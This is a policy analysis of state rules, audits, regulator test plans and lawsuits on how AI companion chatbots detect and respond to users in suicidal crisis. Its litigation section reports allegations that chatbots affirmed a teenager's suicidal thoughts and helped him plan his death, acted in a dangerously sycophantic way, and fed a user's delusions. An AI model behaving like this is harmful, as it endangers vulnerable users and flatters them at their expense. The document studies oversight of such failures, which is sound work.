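Rhode Island requires operators to count how often their protocols are activated, which may differ from the number of referrals. If a classifier flags five messages in one evening but the app shows the helpline card once, an operator might report five activations or one. It should record both figures and state which one it reports. Otherwise, a change in how often the card appears could look like a change in users' distress.

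Colorado's act requires operators to report nearly the same information as California's, but lets the attorney general add to the list. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must also report "any additional metrics necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of their safeguards and protocols. The act doesn't specify those metrics, but the state's proposed rules would.

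### Colorado's draft rule, item by item

The Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, filed its proposed rules on 11 August 2026. Rule 13 covers the annual report. The description below follows the August draft, which the department has since revised.

#### Size and total conversations

Each operator would place itself in one of five tiers by monthly active users, with boundaries at 500,000, one million, five million and 10 million. The tiers would help the department notice implausible reports. If an app with 12 million users reported 50 referrals in a year, the department would have good reason to ask why. But the duties in Rule 13 are the same for every tier, so an app with 3,000 users would have to report as much as one with 30 million.

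The operator would report the number of crisis referrals and the total number of conversations in the same period. This improves on California's report, but the draft doesn't define a conversation. A general assistant usually starts a new conversation each time the user opens a new chat, while a companion app may continue a single one for a year.

Suppose an app has 100,000 users, makes 1,200 referrals in a month, and gives each user one continuous thread. If the operator counts each thread as a conversation, referrals appear in 1.2% of conversations. If it counts each day's chat separately and people use the app 20 days a month, the figure is 0.06%. An operator could honestly use either method, but the rates of two operators that chose differently would not be comparable.

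The draft also doesn't specify whether to count users and conversations in Colorado or everywhere. A company that can't reliably locate its users might prefer a national total. That would be fine for judging the protocol, as long as the company counts referrals and conversations for the same group of users.

#### Referral accuracy

The operator would report the share of its referrals that involved suicidal ideation or a risk of self-harm "as identified under an Evidence-Based Method". As the threshold example showed, an operator can improve this share by detecting fewer people, so the department should consider it alongside evidence on missed cases.

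The draft doesn't say who makes the identification. An operator could have clinicians read a random sample of its referrals. It could also argue that its own classifier is an evidence-based method and use it to grade the same referrals the classifier had triggered. Referral accuracy would then be 100% by definition. The draft doesn't expressly forbid this. A small change would fix the problem by requiring the method that checks a referral to be independent of the one that triggered it.

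The draft doesn't require a minimum sample either. An operator might check 40 referrals or 4,000 and report the same percentage. The department would have to ask how many referrals the operator had checked.

#### Thresholds and human review

Operators would submit their protocols "in sufficient detail" for the department to understand and evaluate each function. The draft gives twelve examples of what a description could include, among them:

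- the methods that identify risk, such as classifiers, keywords and human review;
- the risk levels that the operator distinguishes, and how it defines them;
- whether a person reviews a case, and the threshold for sending it to them;
- when the operator contacts emergency services or other third parties, and what safeguards apply;
- how the operator treats implicit or ambiguous signs;
- how it responds to risk that builds over repeated interactions;
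- how it tells genuine risk from figurative or hypothetical language.

An investigator would learn far more from these answers than from most published protocols. A company that writes only that it "escalates serious cases" would have to explain what counts as serious. But the words "could include" introduce the list, so an operator that omitted one of the examples might still comply if the rest of its description was detailed enough.

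Colorado's escalation duty applies to repeated or severe crisis indicators, and the draft defines both terms. Indicators are repeated if they recur throughout a user's interactions with the service, and severe if an evidence-based method shows a heightened level of risk. An operator that keeps nothing from a chat after it closes would have trouble noticing signs that recur from one week to the next. Its report should therefore state whether it counts repeated signs within one chat or across several.

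#### Risk detected without a response

Perhaps the most revealing of the twelve examples covers any circumstances in which the operator detects risk but provides no crisis resource and involves no human, along with the reason.

An app may have a good reason not to show a crisis referral after a conversation is flagged. The user may have dismissed an earlier banner ten minutes before, or a second model may have classified the first flag as a false alarm. The referral may also be missing because of a fault, such as a failure to display on older phones. A regulator who knew only the number of referrals would not learn about these conversations.

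Suppose the operator of the example app sorts its 11,335 monthly flags into three levels and gives the lowest level only a gentler reply. That policy sounds reasonable if it affects 500 conversations, but much less so if it affects 9,000. The investigator should ask for the count at each level and the share of lowest-level cases in which clinicians later found real risk.

#### Preventing harmful output

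A separate item covers the measures that stop the chatbot from encouraging suicide or self-harm or providing methods. The suggested details include how the operator filters output or trains the model, handles harmful responses that get through, and deals with users who try to get around the safeguards.

Reporting detection and prevention separately makes sense because either can fail without the other. A chatbot could display the 988 number and agree in the same reply that the user's situation is hopeless, and that conversation would still look like a success in the referral count.

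#### How the operator finds its failures

The item on testing and monitoring is more binding than the list of examples, because the operator "must describe" how it measures how well its protocols work. The description must cover how the operator identifies, measures and addresses failures, expressly including failures to detect cases that needed intervention. It must also cover whether the protocols keep working over time and after changes to the service.

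Operators would therefore have to explain how they look for missed cases. An operator that had never read an unflagged conversation would have to say so or describe another method. Operators don't have to give this explanation in California's report or Washington's published count.

The operator must also report the metrics it uses and their values over time. The operator chooses these metrics, so the report would show a fall in sensitivity only if the operator measured it. The operator could instead track only how fast the helpline card loads and how many users tap it. It could also drop a metric the year after the results got worse. The department could prevent such omissions by asking for every metric from the previous report, even if the operator no longer uses it.

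#### Thirty days to produce records or a demonstration

The department could check any part of the submission by asking for the evidence behind it or for a demonstration of the product, and the operator would have 30 days to comply. This is the most valuable part of Rule 13, because the operator writes the rest of the report itself. An operator that knows the department may ask for the spreadsheet behind a percentage has a reason to get it right.

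The power has two weaknesses. First, it covers only elements of the submission, so an operator could object to a request about something its report never mentioned, though the attorney general could still use the ordinary powers of a consumer protection investigation. Second, 30 days is long enough to repair the chatbot, so a demonstration at the end of that time may not show how it behaved during the year under review.

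Rule 13 also doesn't set a period for keeping the records. The same package of rules is stricter about automated decisions on matters such as housing and credit, where a company must keep a record of who did a human review, when, and what evidence they had. A companion chatbot operator could delete its test logs after three months and then have little to produce. To protect itself, it should keep them at least until the department has had time to examine the report that relies on them.

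### What the draft leaves open

The largest gap concerns missed cases. Operators would have to describe how they measure them, but the draft sets no maximum miss rate, no minimum sample and no standard way to report the result. An operator could describe its method as reading 500 unflagged conversations a year, but finding no missed cases in a sample that small would prove very little.

The department could require operators to report an estimated miss rate, the number of conversations behind it and the range of uncertainty, without setting a pass mark. The act's clause on additional metrics seems broad enough to support this. There are reasonable arguments against setting a fixed rate now. The miss rate depends on what counts as real risk, which researchers disagree about, and an operator facing a strict target might narrow its definition until it passed.

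The draft requires more reporting on sexual content than on crises. When minors are exposed to sexual content, the operator must report how many complaints it received, how many it found to be true, how many incidents it discovered itself, and the average and median time it took to resolve complaints. It must also report how many users it first took for adults and later determined to be minors. Rule 13 requires no equivalent counts for crisis failures. The draft's opening definitions cover complaints and "alerts" about any violation of the chatbot provisions, but Rule 13 uses neither term. Requiring the same complaint and incident figures for missed or late crisis responses would be simple.

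#### Reports from other states

An operator could submit a report made for another jurisdiction if it is "reasonably similar in scope and effect". The operator would have to add an appendix with anything missing. It could also submit internal documents with an index showing where to find the required information. The Colorado Department of Law wanted to avoid a report that is overly burdensome or duplicates others, according to its *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*.

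That saves work, and internal documents may be more candid than a report written for a regulator. But the department could receive dozens of reports in different formats, with the most useful figures in appendices. A California report would need a long appendix, because it lacks the total number of conversations, the accuracy of referrals and any account of testing.

The first reports to the two states also cover different years. The July 2027 report to California will cover referrals made in 2026, while Colorado's draft requires figures for 2027. If an operator sent Colorado its California report, the report would contain figures from before Colorado's law applied.

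#### A report on a year that hasn't ended

Under the August draft, the first report is due by 1 July 2027 and must cover calendar year 2027, although half of that year will still be ahead. Later reports are due by 1 July each year and cover the preceding calendar year, so the July 2028 report would cover 2027 again.

The department could resolve this by limiting the first report to January through May, or by accepting a partial report and using the 2028 report to cover the full year. Unless the final rule settles this, an operator should start collecting every required figure on 1 January, because it can't count past conversations or relabel past referrals once it has deleted the data.

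#### Public reports and trade secrets

An earlier version of the bill would have required the department to publish the reports on its website, according to a March fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, says the act has the attorney general's office post the data publicly. Publication would let researchers compare operators. The department could publish the figures and withhold exact thresholds and phrases.

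The act's protection for trade secrets also applies to the figures, so an operator might argue that its referral accuracy is commercially sensitive. The August draft requires developers of automated decision systems who withhold information to name the legal authority for doing so. Rule 13 should require the same of chatbot operators but doesn't, so the department may not know that something is missing.

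### From the August draft to a final rule

The chatbot act lets the attorney general decide whether to adopt rules, while a 2026 law on automated decisions, also covered by the package, requires the department to adopt certain rules before 1 January 2027. The department chose to write chatbot rules partly to clarify what belongs in the annual report. It gathered informal comments until 13 July, filed the draft on 11 August, and asked for written comments by 4 September so that it could circulate a revised version by 23 September. The revised version, called the interim draft, is dated 6 October.

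NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, asked in July for flexible compliance standards and objective criteria for chatbot safety. These requests partly conflict, because a required method for reporting missed cases would be objective but would leave operators less freedom to choose their own metrics.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to Rule 13. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) called the reporting requirements extensive and argued that the 30-day verification power creates "ongoing audit exposure". The Chamber wanted the department to scale the duties to each operator's size using the draft's existing tiers, and to allow reasonable time for verification requests.

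A company with five employees may have no clinician to label its referrals, and with only a few at-risk conversations a month, it could not estimate its sensitivity precisely. The department could let the smallest operators review fewer conversations or share a reviewer. It should not exempt them from demonstrations, which cost little, because a user of a small app is in just as much danger when a referral fails.

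The objection to audit exposure is weaker, because without a power to check the records, the department would have to trust the operator's figures. A longer deadline for large requests would be reasonable, perhaps with a much shorter one for a demonstration, since a working product should be ready to demonstrate at any time.

The interim draft kept 1 January 2027 as the effective date. According to Crenshaw, the department said in its cover letter that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. The Chamber replied that this statement doesn't bind anyone in the future and doesn't define those violations. It asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or else staged deadlines, a grace period or a formal chance to correct mistakes. It also complained that the department had published no quantitative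 estimate of the costs.

The Chamber is right that operators can't rely on the letter, because Attorney General Phil Weiser was the Democratic candidate for governor in November and someone else will enforce the rules for nearly all of 2027. But a twelve-month delay would be a particular problem for crisis protocols. The act's own duties would still begin on schedule, so the first annual reports might contain only referral counts and descriptions of protocols. The department would have to wait another year for the denominator for those counts and the account of missed cases.

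The interim draft also renumbered some rules. Human review of automated decisions moved from Rule 7 to Rule 8, so the annual report may now be in Rule 14. An operator should check the latest version before citing a rule number or building a report around the August wording.

At the public hearing on 26 October, business groups again pressed for more time, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay wanted stronger rules. In July, the three groups had praised the department for using its authority to write rules that support consumers (EPIC, 2026), but by October they were warning about loopholes. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers, the companies that use automated decision systems, continue to avoid responsibility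 for harm. Her testimony was not about companion chatbots, but a similar criticism applies to Rule 13 as long as operators can choose which metrics to report.

Wilson (2026) reported in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* that parents in the group Blue Rising, with Weiser standing beside them, also asked the legislature in October for a stronger law in 2027. They believe phrases such as "reasonable measures" and "technically feasible measures" leave too much to the companies. Only lawmakers can replace these phrases, though the department can explain them in its rules.

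The department doesn't appear to have adopted a final rule by early December 2026. If the chatbot rules are late, the act will still require operators to send the attorney general an annual report with a referral count and both sets of protocols. The department could ask for the missing figures informally, but operators would have a stronger basis for refusing than if a rule required them.

### A request list for an investigator

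An investigator in any state could adapt the following list to the powers available there. The first letter should ask the operator to preserve its logs, test results and old model versions, because routine deletion may otherwise destroy them before the deadline. The operator should remove names and other identifying details from the conversations it hands over.

1. **Every version of the protocol, thresholds, classifier and model used during the period, with dates.** This would reveal whether a sudden change in referrals followed a change in settings, and whether the published protocol was accurate at the time.
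2. **Daily totals of conversations, flags and referrals, by product, language and age group.** A day with normal traffic and no referrals suggests an outage. A language with almost no flags suggests that the classifier doesn't understand it.
3. **The operator's definitions of a conversation, a flag and a referral.** The investigator could then tell whether five banners in one evening count as one referral or five, and whether a banner that never loaded counts at all.
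4. **The number of flagged conversations in which the user received no referral, with the reason for each group.** This would distinguish a deliberate policy, such as hiding repeated banners, from a technical fault.
5. **The labels behind the referral accuracy figure.** The operator should state who reviewed the referrals, how it selected them, what instructions the reviewers had and how often they disagreed. The answer would show whether the classifier had graded itself.
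6. **Any review of unflagged conversations, with the sample size, the selection method and the number of missed cases.** An operator with no such review doesn't know its miss rate. One with a very small review may not know it either.
7. **All test results from before and after release, including failed and abandoned tests.** These would reveal what the operator knew about a weakness, when it learned of it and whether it released the product anyway.
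8. **Complaints and incident records, with the dates when the operator received, investigated and resolved each one.** Several similar complaints before a serious incident would be evidence that the operator had a warning. The investigator should also see how a user or parent makes a complaint, in case the process discourages them.
9. **Times for each stage of escalation, from the flag to human review to the alert.** An average can hide long delays, so the operator should include the slowest cases and separate nights and weekends from working hours.
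10. **A fresh random sample of conversations, chosen by the investigator and including unflagged ones.** Clinicians could label it without seeing the classifier's scores, and the investigator could compare their results with the operator's own estimate. The sample should include extra conversations from just below the threshold.
11. **A live demonstration on ordinary consumer accounts, using messages the operator hasn't seen.** One account should belong to a simulated teenager with a linked parent, so that the investigator can check whether an alert arrives. If the operator has kept an older version of the product, running the same messages on both would reveal recent repairs.
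12. **Totals from helplines or follow-up surveys on how many users reached a counselor.** If thousands of people saw the referral and hardly anyone made contact, the problem may be the design of the referral and not the classifier. If the operator has never tried to find out, its claim that the protocol helps users rests on the referral alone.

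## Independent audits and regulators' own tests

An investigator who sends that request will still work mostly from records the operator made. An outsider can check those records by inspecting the operator's systems or by using the chatbot as a customer would. The two methods tend to find different faults.

### Who can check, and what they can see

| Who checks | What they can see | Main weakness |
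|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the operator | Internal documents and test records, perhaps conversations | The operator chooses and pays the auditor |
| State-designated verification organization | The same, if the operator volunteers | A weak operator won't volunteer |
| Attorney general with test accounts | The product as users see it | No view of real users' missed cases |
| Academic researchers | The public product, sometimes shared data | The company can withdraw access |
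| Journalists | The public product, and what users, families and staff tell them | A few cases, usually the worst |

A tester with an ordinary account sees what a user sees, including a banner that loads late or an alert that never reaches a parent. But when no referral appears, the tester can't tell whether the classifier missed the message or a display fault hid the referral. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the same difficulty with AI systems in general when testers can reach only the outputs that customers see. An auditor with access to the logs could find the cause in minutes, but one who reads only documents might never learn that the referral doesn't appear on older phones.

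Outsiders often notice a fault first. The committee gives the example of Twitter's image-cropping tool. Users noticed in 2020 that it favored white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed this.

Adam's Law will create two channels for outsiders in California to report such findings. From July 2027, operators that admit children must let third parties report child safety incidents to them directly, and the attorney general must open a public complaint channel by 1 January 2028. The act sets no deadline for an operator to answer a report.

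### What SB 813 sets up

SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a voluntary scheme. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. These organizations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

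The act defines AI broadly enough to include companion chatbots and covers audits of compliance with any state law, so a designated organization could check whether an operator's crisis protocol complies with SB 243. But the act expressly allows companies to offer AI systems in California without an audit, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

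SB 813 doesn't set a standard for crisis response either. The June version of the bill would have created a commission to publish minimum compliance standards and stricter "advanced safety standards". Under the final act, the agency sets criteria for the auditors, so two designated organizations could judge the same chatbot by different methods. Their annual reports to the agency and the Legislature must cover their methods, governance and funding, but need not cover how any product performed.

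A companion act, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. From 1 January 2029, only auditors registered with the agency may sell or conduct audits of an AI system's compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor can't audit a system it helped to build or run. It also can't assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the operator in the past 12 months. Individual auditors can't seek a job with the operator during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking one for a year afterward, but the final text lets them seek one as soon as the audit ends.

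### The audit that Adam's Law requires

Adam's Law requires outside audits of operators that let children use their companion chatbots. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before release if the chatbot comes out later, and audits must be repeated every two years. The SAFE KIDS Act, a bill in Congress, would require an audit every year. Illinois requires annual audits, but its law applies to large developers of the most advanced models and covers catastrophic risks, not crisis response.

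The text of the California act on GovBuddy defines the audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes and systems. The auditor reports whether the operator set up and followed policies to comply with the act, and describes the testing behind the operator's safeguards. The act doesn't require the auditor to test the chatbot, so an auditor could confirm that an operator has a crisis protocol and ran its own tests on schedule without sending the chatbot a message.

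The audit also covers only the duties in Adam's Law. SB 243's general crisis protocol, which protects adults, is in a different chapter of the state code, so no outside auditor has to look at it.

The chaptered bill contains two versions of the audit section, and the shorter one applies because AB 1405 became law. The shorter version omits the longer one's independence rules, which AB 1405 largely replaces, and its requirement that the lead auditor certify under penalty of perjury. But AB 1405's rules apply to registered auditors, and the agency begins issuing registration numbers on 1 January 2029, the day the first audits are due. An operator that completes its audit in 2028 must still use an "independent third-party auditor", but AB 1405's rules may not apply to that auditor.

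The California State Senate release on the bill said findings would go to the attorney general, but the attorney general automatically receives only a summary from the operator, with an officer's statement that it is accurate. The attorney general can get the full report only on request and "for cause", and it stays confidential. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a stronger draft from June. That draft would have required annual audits under rules written by the attorney general, who would have received every full report. It would also have let qualified researchers study anonymized, aggregated audit data.

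The attorney general can request the report only "for cause", but the best evidence of a fault may be in the report itself. If a chatbot fails a test that the state runs from its own accounts, that failure could justify the request.

### What decides whether an audit means anything

An auditor who depends on the operator for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee does not depend on the result. The state could reduce this incentive by assigning auditors from a list and paying them from a fee charged to all operators. Anthropic proposed something similar for advanced models in June 2026, including pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer.

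The auditor also needs scenarios the operator hasn't seen. Adam's Law discourages operators from relying on public benchmarks alone in their risk assessments by requiring those that do to explain why. Complete secrecy would be unfair, though, since an operator can't dispute a badly written scenario without reading it. The auditor could disclose the failed scenarios afterward and replace them before the next audit.

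Auditors and regulators should test the product that customers use. A special test system provided by the operator may have a newer classifier, no memory or none of the characters that users made. Adam's Law allows one audit for a set of comparable chatbots. That makes sense for 50 characters with the same model and safeguards, but less so if one of them is instructed to act as a therapist.

An audit report should identify the model, instructions, classifier threshold and characters it covers. Otherwise, an operator could keep advertising a good result for a version it has replaced. A company that updates its model every month would release about 24 versions between audits held two years apart.

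Adam's Law requires a new audit before an update only if the update is a substantial modification and the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The operator does that assessment itself, so it can avoid the advance audit by concluding that the risk has not increased. A better rule would make the audit result expire after any change to the model or crisis classifier unless the new version passed a short retest.

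### A test that an attorney general's office could run

A state office can test a public app without the operator's cooperation. The plan below covers one companion app and takes about three months. Before starting, the office would need legal advice on using invented identities and should write down what counts as a failure under its state's law.

1. **Write 120 scenarios and keep 40 in reserve.** Clinicians write 90 scenarios with real risk and 30 without, half about adults and half about 15-year-olds. The office uses 80 in the first round, 60 of them with risk. It keeps the rest off every chatbot, because a scenario is no longer secret once it is in the operator's logs.
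2. **Open a separate account for each conversation.** A companion app may remember one disclosure and respond differently to the next. Half of the teenage accounts should have a linked parent account, and the office should record when each link became active. OpenAI disputed Common Sense Media's findings partly on that point. In California, the office should also set the phone's age to match the account, because operators can use an age signal from the phone's operating system.
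3. **Build up a history on 30 accounts.** Investigators chat about ordinary subjects for two weeks before the disclosure, to test the effect of memory.
4. **Run each scenario three times on different days.** At least one run should be at night or on a weekend, when the operator may have fewer reviewers. Investigators follow a brief and answer the chatbot's questions. They stop before connecting to a real counselor, so that they don't delay someone in crisis, and the office arranges in advance how to call off any emergency response.
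5. **Record everything the user and parent receive.** The office saves video of both screens with exact times and keeps unedited copies for a possible court case.
6. **Have two clinicians grade each conversation separately.** A third settles disagreements. None of them should know whether the conversation comes from before or after a repair.
7. **Retest after a repair or model change.** The office gives the operator the failed scenarios and a deadline to fix the fault. It then runs those scenarios again together with the 40 from the reserve. A chatbot that passes only the ones its operator has seen still has the underlying problem.

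If the app fails in one in ten at-risk situations, the office has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one failure with 60 scenarios (1 − 0.9⁶⁰). If the app passes all 60, the upper limit on its failure rate is still about 5% overall and 10% for teenagers, who appear in only 30 of the at-risk scenarios. These limits assume that repeated runs of a scenario always give the same result.

The office may not know when the model changes, since operators don't always announce updates. Running ten test conversations a month would take about five hours and could reveal a sudden change. The scenarios used in them would gradually lose their secrecy, so clinicians would need to write new ones.

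#### Hours and cost

The estimate assumes 240 conversations in the first round and 180 in the retest, which covers the 40 reserved scenarios and 20 that failed.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing scenarios | 120 at 1.5 hours | 180 |
| Setting up accounts and running conversations | 420 at 30 minutes | 210 |
| Building up a history | 30 accounts at 2 hours | 60 |
| Grading | Two clinicians at 10 minutes each; a third for one conversation in five | 154 |
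| Legal work, analysis and management | Fixed allowance | 150 |
| **Total** | | **754** |

The test would cost about $103,000, assuming $150 an hour for clinicians, lawyers and analysts, $75 an hour for investigators, and $10,000 for phones and subscriptions. These rates are guesses. Doubling the clinicians' rate would raise the total to about $153,000. Testing a second app at the same time with the same scenarios would cost about $76,000, because the clinicians would already have written them.

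For comparison, California's Government Operations Agency expected enrolling AI auditors under an earlier version of AB 1405 to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The lower figure would pay for 48 of these tests. The auditor register will serve every kind of AI audit, so spending the money on chatbot tests instead wouldn't necessarily be better, but a large state could probably afford a few direct tests a year.

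### Reading real conversations without exposing users

Test accounts can't show how many real users the system missed, so someone outside the company also has to read a sample that includes unflagged conversations.

Adam's Law may not give auditors that sample. It entitles them to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, and an operator could argue that this means policies and test records, not private chats. The conversations that operators must preserve for three years wouldn't help much, because they come only from cases the operator already knows about.

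Privacy rules can also deprive auditors of evidence. The June draft would have required operators to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. This would have protected millions of harmless chats from curious staff and hackers, but left an auditor with only two days of these conversations. An operator that deletes conversations quickly could keep a small random sample in encrypted storage, tell users about it and delete it after the audit.

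Reviewing the sample on the operator's premises would reduce the risk of a leak. It might work like this:

- The auditor chooses the conversations at random from a complete list of identification numbers, so the operator can't leave out awkward ones.
- Software removes names, addresses and contact details before anyone reads the text. A clinician checks a few conversations for details that the software missed, such as the name of a school.
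- Clinicians read on a computer with no internet connection and no way to copy files. They leave with their risk ratings and counts, but no transcripts.
- The operator records who opened each conversation and keeps the sample unchanged in case of a dispute.
- If a reviewer finds someone in immediate danger, the operator's crisis team, which holds the key to the accounts, contacts them.

An intimate conversation can identify someone even after names are removed. A neighbor could recognize a person from a month of messages about a divorce, an illness and a small town. Reviewers should read only as much of a conversation as they need to judge the risk, and shouldn't review conversations with people they might know.

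The California laws conflict on what the auditor can keep. Adam's Law lets the operator restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, but AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to keep the documentation that supports its results for at least ten years. The auditor could comply with both by keeping the ratings and a digital fingerprint of each transcript, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. The operator would have to agree to store the transcripts themselves for the full ten years.

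The aggregated audit data in the June draft would have let academic researchers compare operators but not check whether a clinician had labeled a conversation correctly. Researchers need a separate arrangement for that. An operator could let a few of them relabel a sample of conversations under the same conditions as the auditor and give them the right to publish their results without the operator's approval.

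### The case against audits

The most practical objection is cost. The American Innovators Network, an industry group, argued that the June draft of Adam's Law would impose disproportionate costs on startups. A $100,000 audit every two years would take 5% of revenue from a company that earns $1 million a year, but only 0.01% from one that earns $500 million. The final act exempts operators with revenue below $500 million until 2032, which probably leaves out most companies that sell only companion apps.

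The exemption for small operators is too broad for crisis protocols. These operators could share a set of scenarios and a panel of clinicians, and take a shorter test that checks only referrals and dangerous replies. A state office could also test small apps at its own expense, starting with those with the most teenage users or complaints.

Business groups also object that auditors have no settled standards to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. When Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, David London of the software trade group BSA told MLex (2026) that California should build on national and international standards instead of adding a separate regime. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both bills, although OpenAI would prefer federal requirements.

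The groups have a point about the harder judgments. Clinicians disagree about whether a reply was good enough to send, so an empathy score of 83 out of 100 would imply more precision than anyone has. But auditors don't need an international standard to check whether a 15-year-old who disclosed a suicide plan saw a working crisis number. Audits could start with such facts and leave the quality of the conversation for a separate, more tentative assessment. Auditors would also learn which methods work by using them, which is hard if every state waits for a finished standard.

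False assurance is the objection to audits that should worry regulators most. Parents who read that a chatbot passed an independent audit may supervise it less, even if the auditor only examined policies. AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to disclose anything the auditor didn't assess and any serious gaps in access. But Adam's Law doesn't list those limitations among the required contents of the operator's summary for the attorney general, and it requires only a "high-level summary" of the results on the operator's website. The public could therefore see favorable results without learning about the audit's limitations.

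The attorney general could ask operators to publish the audit's limitations in full, next to the result, the test date and the version tested. The page should also state whether the auditor sent messages to the live app, how many at-risk scenarios it used and whether it read any unflagged conversations. A parent could then see whether the auditor reviewed the company's paperwork or tested what the chatbot does when a child is in danger.

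## Lawsuits over crisis failures and challenges to the laws

Plaintiffs can obtain evidence that operators don't have to disclose in annual reports or audits, including internal messages, test results and risk scores. They can also question employees under oath. But most of these lawsuits begin only after a death, and a settlement can keep the evidence private. As of early December 2026, no American jury seems to have decided whether a chatbot company was liable for a user's suicide, so most public accounts of what the chatbots did are still allegations.

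### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into an exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

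Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument in May 2025 and let most of the claims proceed. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech only at that early stage, so the company could have raised the argument again later. She also allowed the product liability claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed.

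When a company asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not find that Character.AI had caused the death.

Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with the company, its founders and Google, so no jury heard the evidence. The defendants also settled four other families' cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026) reported that the court filings did not disclose the terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen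 suicide* (2026). Lawyers in other cases can cite Conway's ruling, but no other court has to follow it.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* contains seven claims: design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence; violation of California's Unfair Competition Law; wrongful death; and a survival action, which lets a family pursue claims the dead person could have brought. According to Courthouse News, they alleged that ChatGPT went from helping Adam with homework to affirming his suicidal thoughts and helping him plan his death.

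OpenAI denied in its November 2025 answer that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had misused the product and got around its safeguards, that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. It also said the family had quoted his chats selectively.

On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits in California state courts on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, or too eager to agree with users. In one suit, the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleged that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after the upgrade to GPT-4o, according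 to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including these and the Raines', under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. According to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, the cases raise common questions of law and fact. One judge in San Francisco can now decide matters such as which safety records OpenAI must hand over, rather than judges in several counties who might rule differently. Each family must still prove what happened in its own case.

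In July, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) described a case brought by a man with bipolar disorder who survived. A surviving plaintiff can testify about whether he saw a crisis message and why he ignored it, which nobody can do with certainty for someone who died. In October, Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco, including one concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* included his father among the relatives and showed that the litigation was still under way on 1 December.

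A separate case in federal court concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the suit because of a parallel case in state court. He refused in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling concerned which court should hear the claims and did not address whether ChatGPT was to blame.

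Google also faces a lawsuit from the father of a 36-year-old man. Google says Gemini had repeatedly referred the man to a crisis hotline.

| Case | Court | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Federal court, Florida | Settled; terms undisclosed |
| Raine v. OpenAI | San Francisco Superior Court | Pending in the coordinated proceeding |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | California state courts | Pending; coordinated in San Francisco |
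| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | Federal court, California | Judge refused to dismiss or pause it |
| Habib v. OpenAI and three others | San Francisco Superior Court | Filed October 2026 |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | Franklin Circuit Court, Kentucky | No known ruling; company bankrupt |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Florida state court | Pending |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | One court in each state | Filed October 2026 |

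### What state attorneys general have done

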